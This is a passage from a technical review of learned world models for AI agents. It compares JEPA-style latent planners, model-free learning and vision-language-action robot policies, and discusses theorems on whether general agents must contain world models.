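| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded far more often at picking up and placing the box than at simply grasping it. This is odd, though chance may explain some of the difference because there were so few trials. The robot also received more help with picking and placing. It got only one goal image for grasping, but three for picking and placing, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The program worked towards these for four, ten and four steps in turn, so people had already divided the task into stages. People had also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

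In one of the laboratories, the team also planned with Cosmos, a video-generating model with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 million hours of video. They trained it further on the robot recordings so that it could respond to actions. Both models looked only one action ahead. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, with 80 candidates per round of search. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800 candidates, or 1/150 of the time per candidate. It placed the cup in 80 per cent of trials and the box in 50 per cent, whereas Cosmos never placed either. The paper claims higher performance on every skill, but the two models tied at 20 per cent on grasping the box. Cosmos's low scores also partly reflect its slowness, because it could search far fewer candidates.

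### How good is LeWorldModel?

Maes and colleagues tested their much smaller model, LeWorldModel, on four simulated tasks: moving a dot between two rooms, bending a two-joint arm into a given position, pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T) and moving a cube with a robot arm. Each goal was an image from 25 steps after the starting point in a recording, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it. Yu and colleagues later reran LeWorldModel with six random seeds. In the table, the figures for PLDM and DINO-WM come from the original LeWorldModel paper, and QQWorld is Yu and colleagues' modification of LeWorldModel.

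| Model | Two rooms | Two-joint arm | Push-T | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97 | 78 | 78 | 65 | 79.5 |
| DINO-WM | 100 | 79 | 74 | 86 | 84.8 |
| LeWorldModel, rerun | 84 | 83 | 85 | 67 | 79.8 |
| QQWorld | 94 | 85 | 91 | 70 | 85.1 |

The original paper reports a 96 per cent success rate for LeWorldModel on Push-T, based on three training runs tested on the same 50 problems. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) tested it on five tiers of Push-T problems, with 1,200 trials per tier. LeWorldModel succeeded in 86 per cent of trials on the easiest tier and 25 per cent on the hardest. The 86 per cent figure is probably closer to the truth than the original 96. DINO-WM's success rate fell from 70 per cent on the easiest tier to 23 per cent on the hardest.

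LeWorldModel's advantages are simpler training and speed, though on these numbers it doesn't plan better than its predecessors on average. It finishes planning in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because it represents each image with one vector while DINO-WM uses about 200. PLDM is just as compact and about as fast. When Maes and colleagues gave LeWorldModel and DINO-WM the same amount of computation, LeWorldModel did much better on both Push-T and the cube.

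Its representation also captures some physics. Maes and colleagues altered recordings and measured the gap between predicted and observed representations. The gap rose sharply when an object teleported but did not change significantly when an object changed colour. A small network could predict the cube's position from the representation almost perfectly, but could barely recover its orientation. Also training the model to reconstruct the image cut its success rate on Push-T from 96 to 86 per cent. Hafner and colleagues found the reverse for DreamerV3, though Push-T has a plain background and very few objects.

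In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DINO-WM, kept the encoder frozen and varied the design choices one at a time. The cross-entropy method with squared distance was the best planner for both simulated navigation and real robot data. The other best choices depended on the task. A small encoder, a 6-layer predictor and training on predictions two steps ahead worked best for navigation, while the robot data required a large encoder, 12 layers and predictions six steps ahead. A model combining the best choices beat both DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC.

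The best encoders in both cases came from the DINO family, which is trained on still images, although Terver and colleagues also tried the encoders of V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. DINO's features keep a lot of detail about where things are, which may matter more for moving an object than knowing how videos continue. So predicting in a latent space seems to help planning even when the space comes from another method.

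### Distant goals

In all these tests the goal is close, or people supply intermediate goals. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured how far ahead such a model can guide a robot. At many points in expert demonstrations of simulated tasks, a world model scored the expert's next five steps and 100 random alternatives by how close each came to a later frame. The model reliably scored the expert's actions above the random ones only when that frame was five to ten steps ahead, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. The range was no greater on recordings of real robots, and V-JEPA 2-AC performed close to chance at ten steps.

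A bigger network doesn't solve this. A predictor 81 times larger made more accurate predictions but had the same range. Scale also improved prediction in *RoboJEPA* (2026), where only the larger models predicted contact between a robot and the object it was handling. But better predictions help little if the planner scores them badly. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, success still fell from 92 to 41 per cent as the target moved from five to twenty steps ahead. The learned model reached 40 per cent at twenty steps.

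The problem is that distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress. Getting to the other side of a wall may require walking away from the goal to find a door, and a robot has to move its gripper around an object before lifting it. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead gives such detours a poor score. Predicting all the way to the goal helps, but takes more computation. For distant goals, Alrasheed and colleagues' planner succeeded in 30 per cent of trials when it predicted five steps and replanned, and in 47 per cent when it predicted as far as the goal. With nearby subgoals taken from an expert's demonstration, it succeeded in 76 per cent.

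One remedy is to learn a better distance. Destrade and colleagues trained the encoder so that the distance between two representations approximated how hard it was to get from one situation to the other, much as a critic would estimate it. Their best version allowed the distance from A to B to differ from that from B to A. It raised the success rate from 55 to 71 per cent on the wall task with short steps and from 54 to 63 per cent in the maze. The estimates were still poor for distant goals, which rarely appeared in training.

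A planner can also score the wrong state. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, note that a planner often scores the predicted state at the end of its plan but carries out only the first part before replanning. The agent may then never reach the state it scored. Scoring the state at the moment of replanning repaired the failures of LeWorldModel-style models on Push-T and the two-room task, so poor performance doesn't always mean that the world model is bad.

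A hierarchy would supply the subgoals that an expert had to provide in Alrasheed and colleagues' experiment. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) presents a method that plans from the top down, as H-JEPA does, but its coarse and fine models share one latent space. The method improved long-range planning with three kinds of latent world model on four sets of tasks. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds a similar coarse planner to LeWorldModel.

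Zhang and colleagues' work on H-JEPA showed why subgoals help. Along an expert's path, the distance to the final goal often stalled or rose, while the distance to the next subgoal fell almost continuously. On a scale where 1 means a fall at every step, the subgoal distances scored between 0.89 and 1.00 and the final-goal distances between 0.48 and 0.75. But adding levels doesn't always help, and in the maze where three levels had reached the goal 73 per cent of the time, four levels reached it 63 per cent of the time.

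These results cover a narrow range of problems. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers currently evaluate planning with JEPA world models on Push-T and two navigation tasks, and that few papers report results on other tasks.

### What a well-spread representation can leave out

Maes and colleagues suspected that SIGReg caused LeWorldModel's weak result in the two-room task, the simplest of the four. A dot's position takes only two numbers to describe, and such simple data may not spread naturally over a bell curve in 192 dimensions. Yet LeWorldModel's representation did contain the position, since a small network could recover it almost perfectly.

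Yu and colleagues found that the representations weren't close to the intended distribution in the first place. About 31 per cent of them lay in an outer region that should hold 10 per cent. They traced this to the Epps–Pulley test, which pulls an isolated outlier at distance h back towards the centre with a force proportional to

h e^{−h²/4}.

This force is strongest at a distance of about 1.4. At a distance of 6 it is more than a thousand times weaker, so the outliers that most need correcting hardly move. QQWorld instead sorts the projected numbers and pulls each towards the value expected at that rank in a bell curve, and the pull grows with the gap. The share in the outer region fell to 12 per cent, and success in the two-room task rose from 84 to 94 per cent.

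Enforcing the bell curve more strictly helped, which counts against the idea that it is wrong for simple worlds. But Sub-JEPA, which applies the constraint only within smaller parts of the representation, did equally well on the same task. The evidence so far doesn't show whether the constraint was too weak or applied too broadly.

A more serious problem is that a representation can satisfy SIGReg perfectly and still leave out everything an agent needs. Suppose the training videos come from thousands of different rooms. An encoder could assign each room a random point from a bell curve and output that point for every frame filmed there. Consecutive representations would be identical, so the prediction error would be zero, and the points would have the distribution SIGReg requires across a batch. But the representation would identify only the room and contain nothing about the robot. Zhang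 and colleagues show that this solution is always available when the regulariser constrains only the overall distribution of representations and not how they change over time.

This also happens in practice. When they trained the model on the same collection of robot videos as V-JEPA 2-AC, in which the scene changes with every recording, its plans were no better than leaving the arm still. Differences between recordings made up 75 per cent of the variation in its representations, compared with 28 per cent in the simulated cube task, where the scene hardly changes. V-JEPA 2-AC had avoided this problem because its encoder was already frozen.

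To solve this, Zhang and colleagues trained another network to infer the action taken between two consecutive representations, which it can do only if the representations show how the arm moved. With this addition the model produced useful plans, and a second level improved them further. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports a milder form of the same failure, in which the encoder doesn't collapse but omits physical quantities that planning requires. Training the encoder directly on those quantities improved planning, especially when data were scarce. Someone has to choose the quantities, as with the extra outputs LeCun suggested in 2022, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method needs only the recorded actions.

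## The case for agents without an explicit world model

Training a JEPA world model requires a defence against collapse, a representation that keeps the right details and a good measure of distance to the goal. A mistake in any of these can spoil the agent's plans. Some researchers would instead train an agent to act without an explicit world model and expect it to learn whatever it needs to know. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) traces this view to *Intelligence without representation*, a 1991 essay by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks.

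### Brooks's layered robots

Many early mobile robots followed a fixed sequence of sensing their surroundings, updating a central model, planning with it and then moving. Brooks thought the central model was the weak point. It took a long time to build, an error in it affected every later step, and it could be out of date before the robot moved. He argued that the world is its own best model because it is always current and complete, so a robot that senses the relevant part of it often enough doesn't need a copy. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) also argues that the design of computers had led researchers to a picture of thought quite unlike animal intelligence.

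Allen, one of Brooks's first robots, had three layers of control. The lowest treated every object its sonar detected as a force pushing the robot away, and stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. The next layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so and combined it with those forces, so the robot wandered without hitting anything. The third looked for distant places and steered towards them. All three ran at once, each with its own access to the sensors. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, which otherwise kept running unchanged. Engineers got each layer working in a real office before they added the next.

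None of these layers needed a shared description of the office. Avoiding a chair took only the latest sonar readings, and the layers could coordinate by sensing the physical changes that other layers caused. For example, in Herbert, a later robot that collected drink cans, the part that found a can drove the robot up to it but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the fingers closed when something interrupted a beam of light between them. If a person put a can in its hand, Herbert carried it off as if it had found the can on a desk.

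This approach is limited because sensors can detect only what is already there. A robot at the top of a staircase can sense the drop, but it can't sense what would happen if it drove over the edge. To avoid falling, it must either predict the fall or follow a rule someone has given it against driving over edges. Brooks's engineers supplied such rules, so their knowledge of how robots and obstacles behave went into the design. The laboratory also built a robot that stored knowledge. Toto learned a map of landmarks and used it to find its way back to them, though it spread the map across many small behaviours instead of keeping it in one place.

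### Learning without a transition function

Brooks's engineers wrote their robots' rules by hand. Model-free learning lets an agent acquire rules from experience, still without a model. In Q-learning, a standard method from 1989, the agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, its estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each step, it adjusts one of these numbers:

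Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward it received, s′ is the state it reached, η sets the size of the adjustment and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the can-collecting robot from Sutton and Barto's textbook has these stored values:

| Battery charge | Search | Wait | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | – |
| Low | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With a high charge, the robot goes searching, finds three cans and ends up with a low charge. The best stored value for a low charge is 4. If η is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the new value of searching on a high charge is

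5 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 4 − 5) = 5.16.

This calculation does not use the transition function P(s′ | s, a). The robot used the charge it ended up with, without estimating how likely that outcome was. To choose its next action, it looks up the largest number in the row for a low charge, which is 4, and goes to recharge.

A model-based robot might know that three cans are typical and that the charge stays high after 70 per cent of searches. From the same table, it could calculate the value of searching in one go:

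3 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4) = 7.23.

Q-learning approximates such averages through many small corrections, because the charge stays high after about 70 per cent of trips. The probabilities influence the stored values, but the robot can't recover them from any one value. The robot can also replay recorded trips to learn more from each, but a recording contains no information about actions the robot didn't take.

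### Errors, and accuracy in the wrong place

An agent that relies on a model inherits the model's mistakes. Richens and colleagues describe the model's accuracy as a fundamental limit on the agent's performance, and point out that accurate models of real systems can be extremely hard to learn. The survey *World Models* calls this problem model bias and notes that model-free agents avoid it because they don't rely on predictions several steps ahead. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent survived in its simulated game by methods that failed in the real one.

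But model-free agents also make errors. Q-learning uses the largest of several estimates, which is often too high. If two actions are both worth 4 and the robot's estimates are 3 and 5, it will use 5. Real experience eventually corrects such mistakes, but gathering it can be expensive, and even an imperfect world model may be worth having if the alternative is to break many robots. Yang (2026) observes in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning have excelled in games, mathematics and coding, where a failed attempt costs little. Yang argues that the cost of acting holds them back in robotics and laboratory science, and that a world model could supply the missing practice.

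A subtler objection is that developers usually train a model to predict accurately, while the agent needs it to lead to good decisions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The two aims can conflict on the padded icy path, where the true chance of crossing is 0.7 and any estimate above 0.6 leads to the right choice. An estimate of 0.95 therefore leads to the right choice and 0.55 to the wrong one, even though 0.55 is closer to the true chance.

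Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 of a simulated running body called the half-cheetah. They measured how much probability each model gave to the states that actually followed, and how much reward an agent earned by planning with it. When they measured accuracy on recordings of expert behaviour, agents using more accurate models tended to earn more reward. On data spread across all the situations the agent might meet, they found no clear relationship between accuracy and reward.

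They then took a good model of the pole and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without reducing accuracy. The average reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy on the test data rose slightly. The plans made with the two models were almost the same except for one spike. The researchers had to look for such a model, so this result doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. The weak relationship across thousands of normally trained models is better evidence of a practical problem, although both tasks were small.

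Advocates of world models have tried to fix how the models are trained. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to situations near an expert's path, which helped when data were scarce but required knowing a good path in advance. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, trained the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the agent's expected reward. Their agent roughly matched earlier model-based agents and beat them on some tasks where exploration was hard. Another remedy is to train the model to predict only rewards, values and actions, as MuZero does. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, survey many such remedies but still consider the best way to learn a model an open question.

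These remedies have a drawback, since a model fitted closely to one task, like MuZero's, is harder to reuse for another. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that an agent with a single task can often tolerate the mismatch, but that the mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes.

### Paying once, in training

A planner using LeWorldModel may try 9,000 sequences of actions before the agent moves. A policy needs only one pass through a network because it learned to choose good actions during training. This difference may decide whether a robot catches a falling cup.

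This is a good argument against searching when making a decision, but not against world models, since Dreamer trains its policy in a world model and that policy also acts without searching. The reduction in computation also lasts only as long as the policy is given the kinds of goals it was trained for. The case for a policy is therefore much stronger if one network can be trained for an enormous range of goals, which developers of robot models are now trying to achieve.

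### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes the first VLA, Google's RT-2 of 2023. Its developers started with a language model that could also interpret images and trained it to answer with numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". These set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it should open. The robot moved a few inches, the model received a new image, and the cycle repeated, often dozens of times per task.

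RT-2 combined what it had learned from the internet with recordings of people remotely controlling 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. When told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot put it beside her photograph, though she appeared nowhere in the robot data. The modern form of the argument for a single network is that, with enough training data, it will learn whatever helps it act, including things no designer would have thought to put in a world model.

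Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a leading current system from Physical Intelligence, a company that former Google roboticists helped to found. It has about 5 billion parameters. Most of them belong to a pretrained vision-language model, which processes the instruction and views from up to four cameras, including frames from the last few seconds. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses the result to produce the next 50 movements. It begins with random numbers and refines them in five steps. This lets it commit to one of several good movements, where a network that made a single best guess might average them into a bad one. Training maximizes, approximately,

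log π(a_t, …, a_{t+H} | o_{t−T}, …, o_t, C),

the probability of the recorded actions, given recent observations o and a prompt C. The policy isn't asked to predict the next image.

Besides the instruction, the prompt can state how fast and how well the robot in a recording did the task, and whether it made a mistake. This lets the model learn from failures without copying them, because at run time the operators ask for high quality and no mistakes. Most of the robots take 50 actions per second and carry out 15 or 25 before switching to a new sequence. Training prepares the model for delays of up to 0.24 seconds. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan each action, though on different hardware and tasks.

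With no extra training for each task, π0.7 roughly matched specialised models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It also controlled a type of robot for which there were no laundry-folding recordings, and folded a T-shirt about as well as expert human operators did on their first try with that robot. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google's newest VLA in November. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot using it sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, while a second model kept track of the overall job. Google did not disclose the number of trials.

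VLAs that learn by imitation also have a mismatch because, as Zhu points out, imitation rewards agreement with the demonstrator rather than success, so it provides no way to surpass the demonstrations. Small errors also lead the robot into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger ones. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) addressed these problems by letting an earlier model practise on real robots. They trained a second network to estimate how many steps remained in the task. If it estimates 100 steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 30, the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations. The VLA then trains on all the recordings, with labels marking the actions that did better than expected, and at run time the operators request that kind of action. This more than doubled the robots' output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. The method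 is model-free because the second network predicts progress but not what the robot will see next.

Even so, π0.7 isn't a pure example of an agent without a world model. It can also take as input images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, generated by a separate model that Ai and colleagues call a "lightweight world model". This model supplies a new image at least every four seconds, and the images made π0.7 better at following complicated instructions. Because the image generator receives an instruction rather than a proposed movement, it can depict an open drawer but can't predict whether a particular pull would jam it. The policy receives a goal from the generator but still has to find the movements without comparing their consequences.

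### Two claims about what agents need

Debates about world models often confuse the claim that an agent can manage without knowing how its environment changes with the claim that nobody needs to build a component to hold that knowledge. Allen is some evidence that an agent can do simple things with very little of this knowledge. The success of VLAs supports only the claim about components, because a network that folds laundry on an unfamiliar robot may well have learned a great deal about how cloth moves. Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment.

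Many developers who reject a separate world model still want their agents to have the knowledge it would provide. *WMLLM* (2026) describes a language-model agent that uses one network to predict the outcomes relevant to its decision and then to act, and notes that separate modules require extra modelling and coordination. Zhu explains how ordinary next-word training can produce such a network. If a recording alternates between observations and actions, predicting each action trains a policy and predicting each observation trains a world model. Coordination is also difficult in practice. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents generally did worse when told to consult a world model than when they could choose whether to, although this may be only because they lacked practice with one.

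The best reply to the claim about components is that knowledge is easier to use when one can find it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) observes that current language-model agents' knowledge of their environments is scattered across prompts, network weights, databases, tools and control code, which makes it hard to inspect or update. If someone pads the icy path, an engineer can correct one number in an explicit model. With a language-model agent, the engineer can mention the padding in the prompt but must run the agent to find out whether it will draw the right conclusion. Zhu adds that a network trained to continue sequences plausibly may still be wrong about the effects of unfamiliar actions.

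Researchers who favour learning from experience may support or oppose explicit world models. Richard Sutton, one of the best-known advocates of learning from experience, designed Dyna, which learns a world model. The Alberta Plan, a research programme he and two colleagues published in 2022, still lists a learned transition model among the basic parts of an agent. Sutton's agents must learn that model from their own experience, just as they learn their policy.

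## Must a general agent contain a world model?

Sutton's agents learn a transition model because they are designed to. Perhaps any sufficiently capable agent has to learn one, whatever its design. In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued for something like this with the good regulator theorem, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A thermostat, for example, is a regulator because it keeps a room at a steady temperature.

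Conant and Ashby proved much less than their claim that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system," as Richens and colleagues point out. They showed that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always take the same action in the same state. They counted this mapping from states to actions as the model, even though it may assign the same action to every state. For example, if a room keeps its temperature as long as the door is shut, a device that always holds the door shut is a perfect regulator, but nobody could learn from it what would happen if the door opened.

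In a 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a world model more strictly, as an estimate of the transition function with a known limit on its error. They prove that anyone can calculate such an estimate from the choices of an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, whatever its training or architecture.

### The assumptions and the error bound

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always knows which one it is in. The transition probabilities don't change over time. There are at least two actions, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. This last condition excludes irreversible accidents, such as a robot breaking beyond repair. The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses each action based on a goal and the history so far.

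A simple goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of goals in it. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible policy for the same goal. If the best policy succeeded in 80 per cent of cases, an agent with δ = 0.1 would have to succeed in at least 72 per cent. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal of depth n or less. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Then, for n greater than 1,

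|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.033 at a depth of 501. Even an agent that often fails must have learned a lot if it can pursue long enough goals. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but the error is still at most about 0.105 at a depth of 451.

For rare events, the error limit can exceed the probability being estimated. If P is 0.01, the limit at a depth of 51 and δ = 0.1 is 0.021, about twice the true probability, so the estimate could be zero. An agent can therefore meet the standard without knowing about an accident that happens once in a hundred attempts.

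### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose an engineer wants to find out from an agent how likely the agent is to get across the icy path. The true probability is 0.7, as before, and the agent can always return to the start and try again. The engineer gives the agent the goal of either raising its left hand and then getting across at most k times in ten attempts, or raising its right hand and then getting across more than k times.

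Whichever hand it raises, the agent can do no better than keep returning and trying. Its chance of success therefore depends only on k and on the probability of crossing:

| k | Left hand: at most k crossings | Right hand: more than k crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

An optimal agent raises its right hand for every k up to 6 and its left hand from 7 on. The switch comes at the median number of crossings, so the engineer divides 7 by 10 and gets 0.7. The engineer needs only the agent's first action for each k, and the agent never has to step on the ice. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

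A less reliable agent switches at a less predictable point. With δ = 0.5, it may choose any alternative that is at least half as likely to succeed as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. More attempts make the estimate more precise, because the proportion of crossings varies less. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, and raising a hand adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For an agent with δ = 0, the error bound is the standard deviation of the proportion of successes over the same number of real attempts, so the engineer can learn roughly as much by questioning the agent as by making the attempts.

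The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n. The proof uses only a small set of these goals, but they can still be complicated. The formal version of "at most five crossings in ten attempts", for example, lists 638 different orders of success and failure as separate alternatives. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as several crossings in a row or a single fall. If the probability of crossing is 0.7, three crossings in a row have a probability of 0.343 and four have 0.240, while a fall has 0.3. An optimal agent would therefore choose three crossings over a fall, but a fall over four crossings. Those two choices show that the probability of crossing is between 0.68 and 0.72. For a fixed failure rate below one half, the error with such goals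 shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

This does not work for an agent whose goals must all come true at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. To get across in one step, it needs to know which path is likelier to succeed, but not how likely. Its choices would be equally correct if every path had a 90 per cent chance of success or a 1 per cent chance. The probabilities themselves start to matter when the agent has to compare sequences of events.

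### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. They then gave the agents goals with two alternatives, similar to the choice between crossings and a fall. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

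| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every goal depth and amount of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered the transition function fairly accurately from agents whose average failure rate was low. Increasing the goal depth improved accuracy up to a depth of about 50 and hardly at all after that, presumably because the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

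But these agents were all model-based, meaning that each had estimated the transition function from its experience and planned with the estimate. The procedure had to recover the model from their choices alone, but the experimenters already knew that there was one to find. The experiment shows that the method still works when agents fail in ways the theorem doesn't allow for, but not that an agent trained without an explicit model becomes competent enough for the method to work.

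### How much one task requires

The theorem applies to agents that can pursue a particular set of goals, and a general agent may not need to be good at those. A household robot might cook and clean well in any kitchen and still be unable to judge whether it would drop more than seven eggs in a hundred. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object that the class of goals "feels unnatural" and consider a more common case, an agent that maximizes a single reward.

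They start from complete ignorance, in which every possible transition function is equally likely, and calculate how much one would learn about the environment from seeing the optimal policy. The answer is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, it comes to

20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits.

The policy of a perfect specialist reveals almost nothing about how its environment works. If each of the five actions is equally likely to be the best in a given state before we see the policy, learning the best one provides 2.3 bits, or about 46 bits across all 20 states. The transition function of such an environment consists of 1,900 independent probabilities, and a computer commonly uses 64 bits to store one number. The agent may know more than its policy reveals, but the task doesn't require it to.

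The result holds for any reward that varies with the state, but only for policies that are exactly optimal, deterministic and memoryless. It is consistent with the theory of value equivalence, under which a model like MuZero's can omit whatever doesn't affect its task.

Most agents that people want to build lie between the specialist with one reward and the agent that can weigh any two sequences of events. Richens and colleagues found a set of goals sufficient to force an agent to learn the transition function, and they expect many others exist. Nobody has shown that the tasks of a household robot or a coding agent form such a set.

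### Randomness and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see the whole state. Cifuentes extends the theorem to both cases, with some qualifications. For randomized agents, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise the theorem would have to cover an agent that tosses a coin for every either-or goal. The chances of the two alternatives add up to one, so this agent would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices would reveal nothing.

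The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states and there is no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the icy path as often as the goal requires, without noticing. It only has to get the first action right, and for that it must know the probability of crossing. As Cifuentes acknowledges, the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly. It would certainly fail if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, since an agent to which everything looks the same could then be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

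Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, instead tests agents with bets on whether a certain observation will follow a certain series of actions. The agent has to do well only on average, which is more realistic than limiting its failures at every goal. When the agent sees the full state, one can still estimate the transition function. The upper bound on the average error falls as the number of attempts grows, towards a floor set by the average failure rate.

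When part of the state is hidden, different environments can produce the same observations, so no test of this kind can determine the underlying probabilities. Nayebi proves that a successful agent must still be able to tell which outcomes are likely, as long as the bets include many with a clear yes and many with a clear no. Otherwise an agent that always gave the same answer might do well, which was the flaw in the good regulator theorem. Simple bets show only whether the agent treats an event as more or less likely than not. To find the probability it assigns, one can offer it a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the event has a probability of 0.7, a good agent will bet on it until the lottery's chance exceeds 0.7.

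An agent's need to predict is less surprising when it has to win bets about the future than when it has to act. Nayebi accepts that the result depends on the tasks, and that no theorem can prove an agent must make distinctions that don't affect whether it achieves its goals.

An agent may need to remember much less than a transition function. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that aren't told which of several environments they are in and have to work it out from experience. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, and any good policy is likely to reach that state, the agent's memory must differ between them. Suppose the padded icy path has a 0.7 chance of a crossing on cold days and 0.55 on mild ones. Its value is then 7 on cold days and 5.5 on mild ones, while the safe path is worth 6, so the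 agent must remember what kind of day it is. A single bit is enough for that, but neither probability could be recovered from it. Yamin and colleagues also prove that local transition probabilities can be recovered from memory, but for this they need the further assumption that the memory is good enough to estimate how well each action would serve certain goals that test one-step predictions.

### Adapting to a changed environment

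The 2025 theorem concerns an agent that receives new goals in an unchanging environment. A year earlier, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt had proved a similar result about changes to the environment itself. They showed that if an agent chooses well after learning what has changed, and does so across a wide enough range of changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents what influences what. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which the agent's actions affect its environment.

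Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose the state includes the temperature outside and the reading on a thermometer, which always change together. The transition function predicts both, but it doesn't determine which one causes the other. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing this. But if someone warms the thermometer by hand, the agent has to know that this won't change the temperature outside.

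The transition function contains some causal knowledge, since it gives the probable effects of each action. Nayebi shows that the function doesn't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. For example, an agent might face two icy paths, each with a 0.7 chance of crossing safely, and fall on the left one. If the previous night's temperature determines the state of both paths, the agent would have fallen on the right one too, but if the paths vary independently, it would still have had a 0.7 chance of crossing there. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so even an agent that is optimal for every goal in the theorem might not be able to tell which case it is in.

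### Is there a model-free path?

The theorem does not show that model-free training can't produce a general agent. Richens and colleagues conclude from it that there is "no model-free path to general agents," which follows from their assumptions if "model-free" means having no knowledge of the transition function. But the term normally describes how an agent learns, and the theorem doesn't restrict that. An agent could learn by trial and error or by imitation, without anyone building a model for it, and still meet the standard. It would then have an implicit world model.

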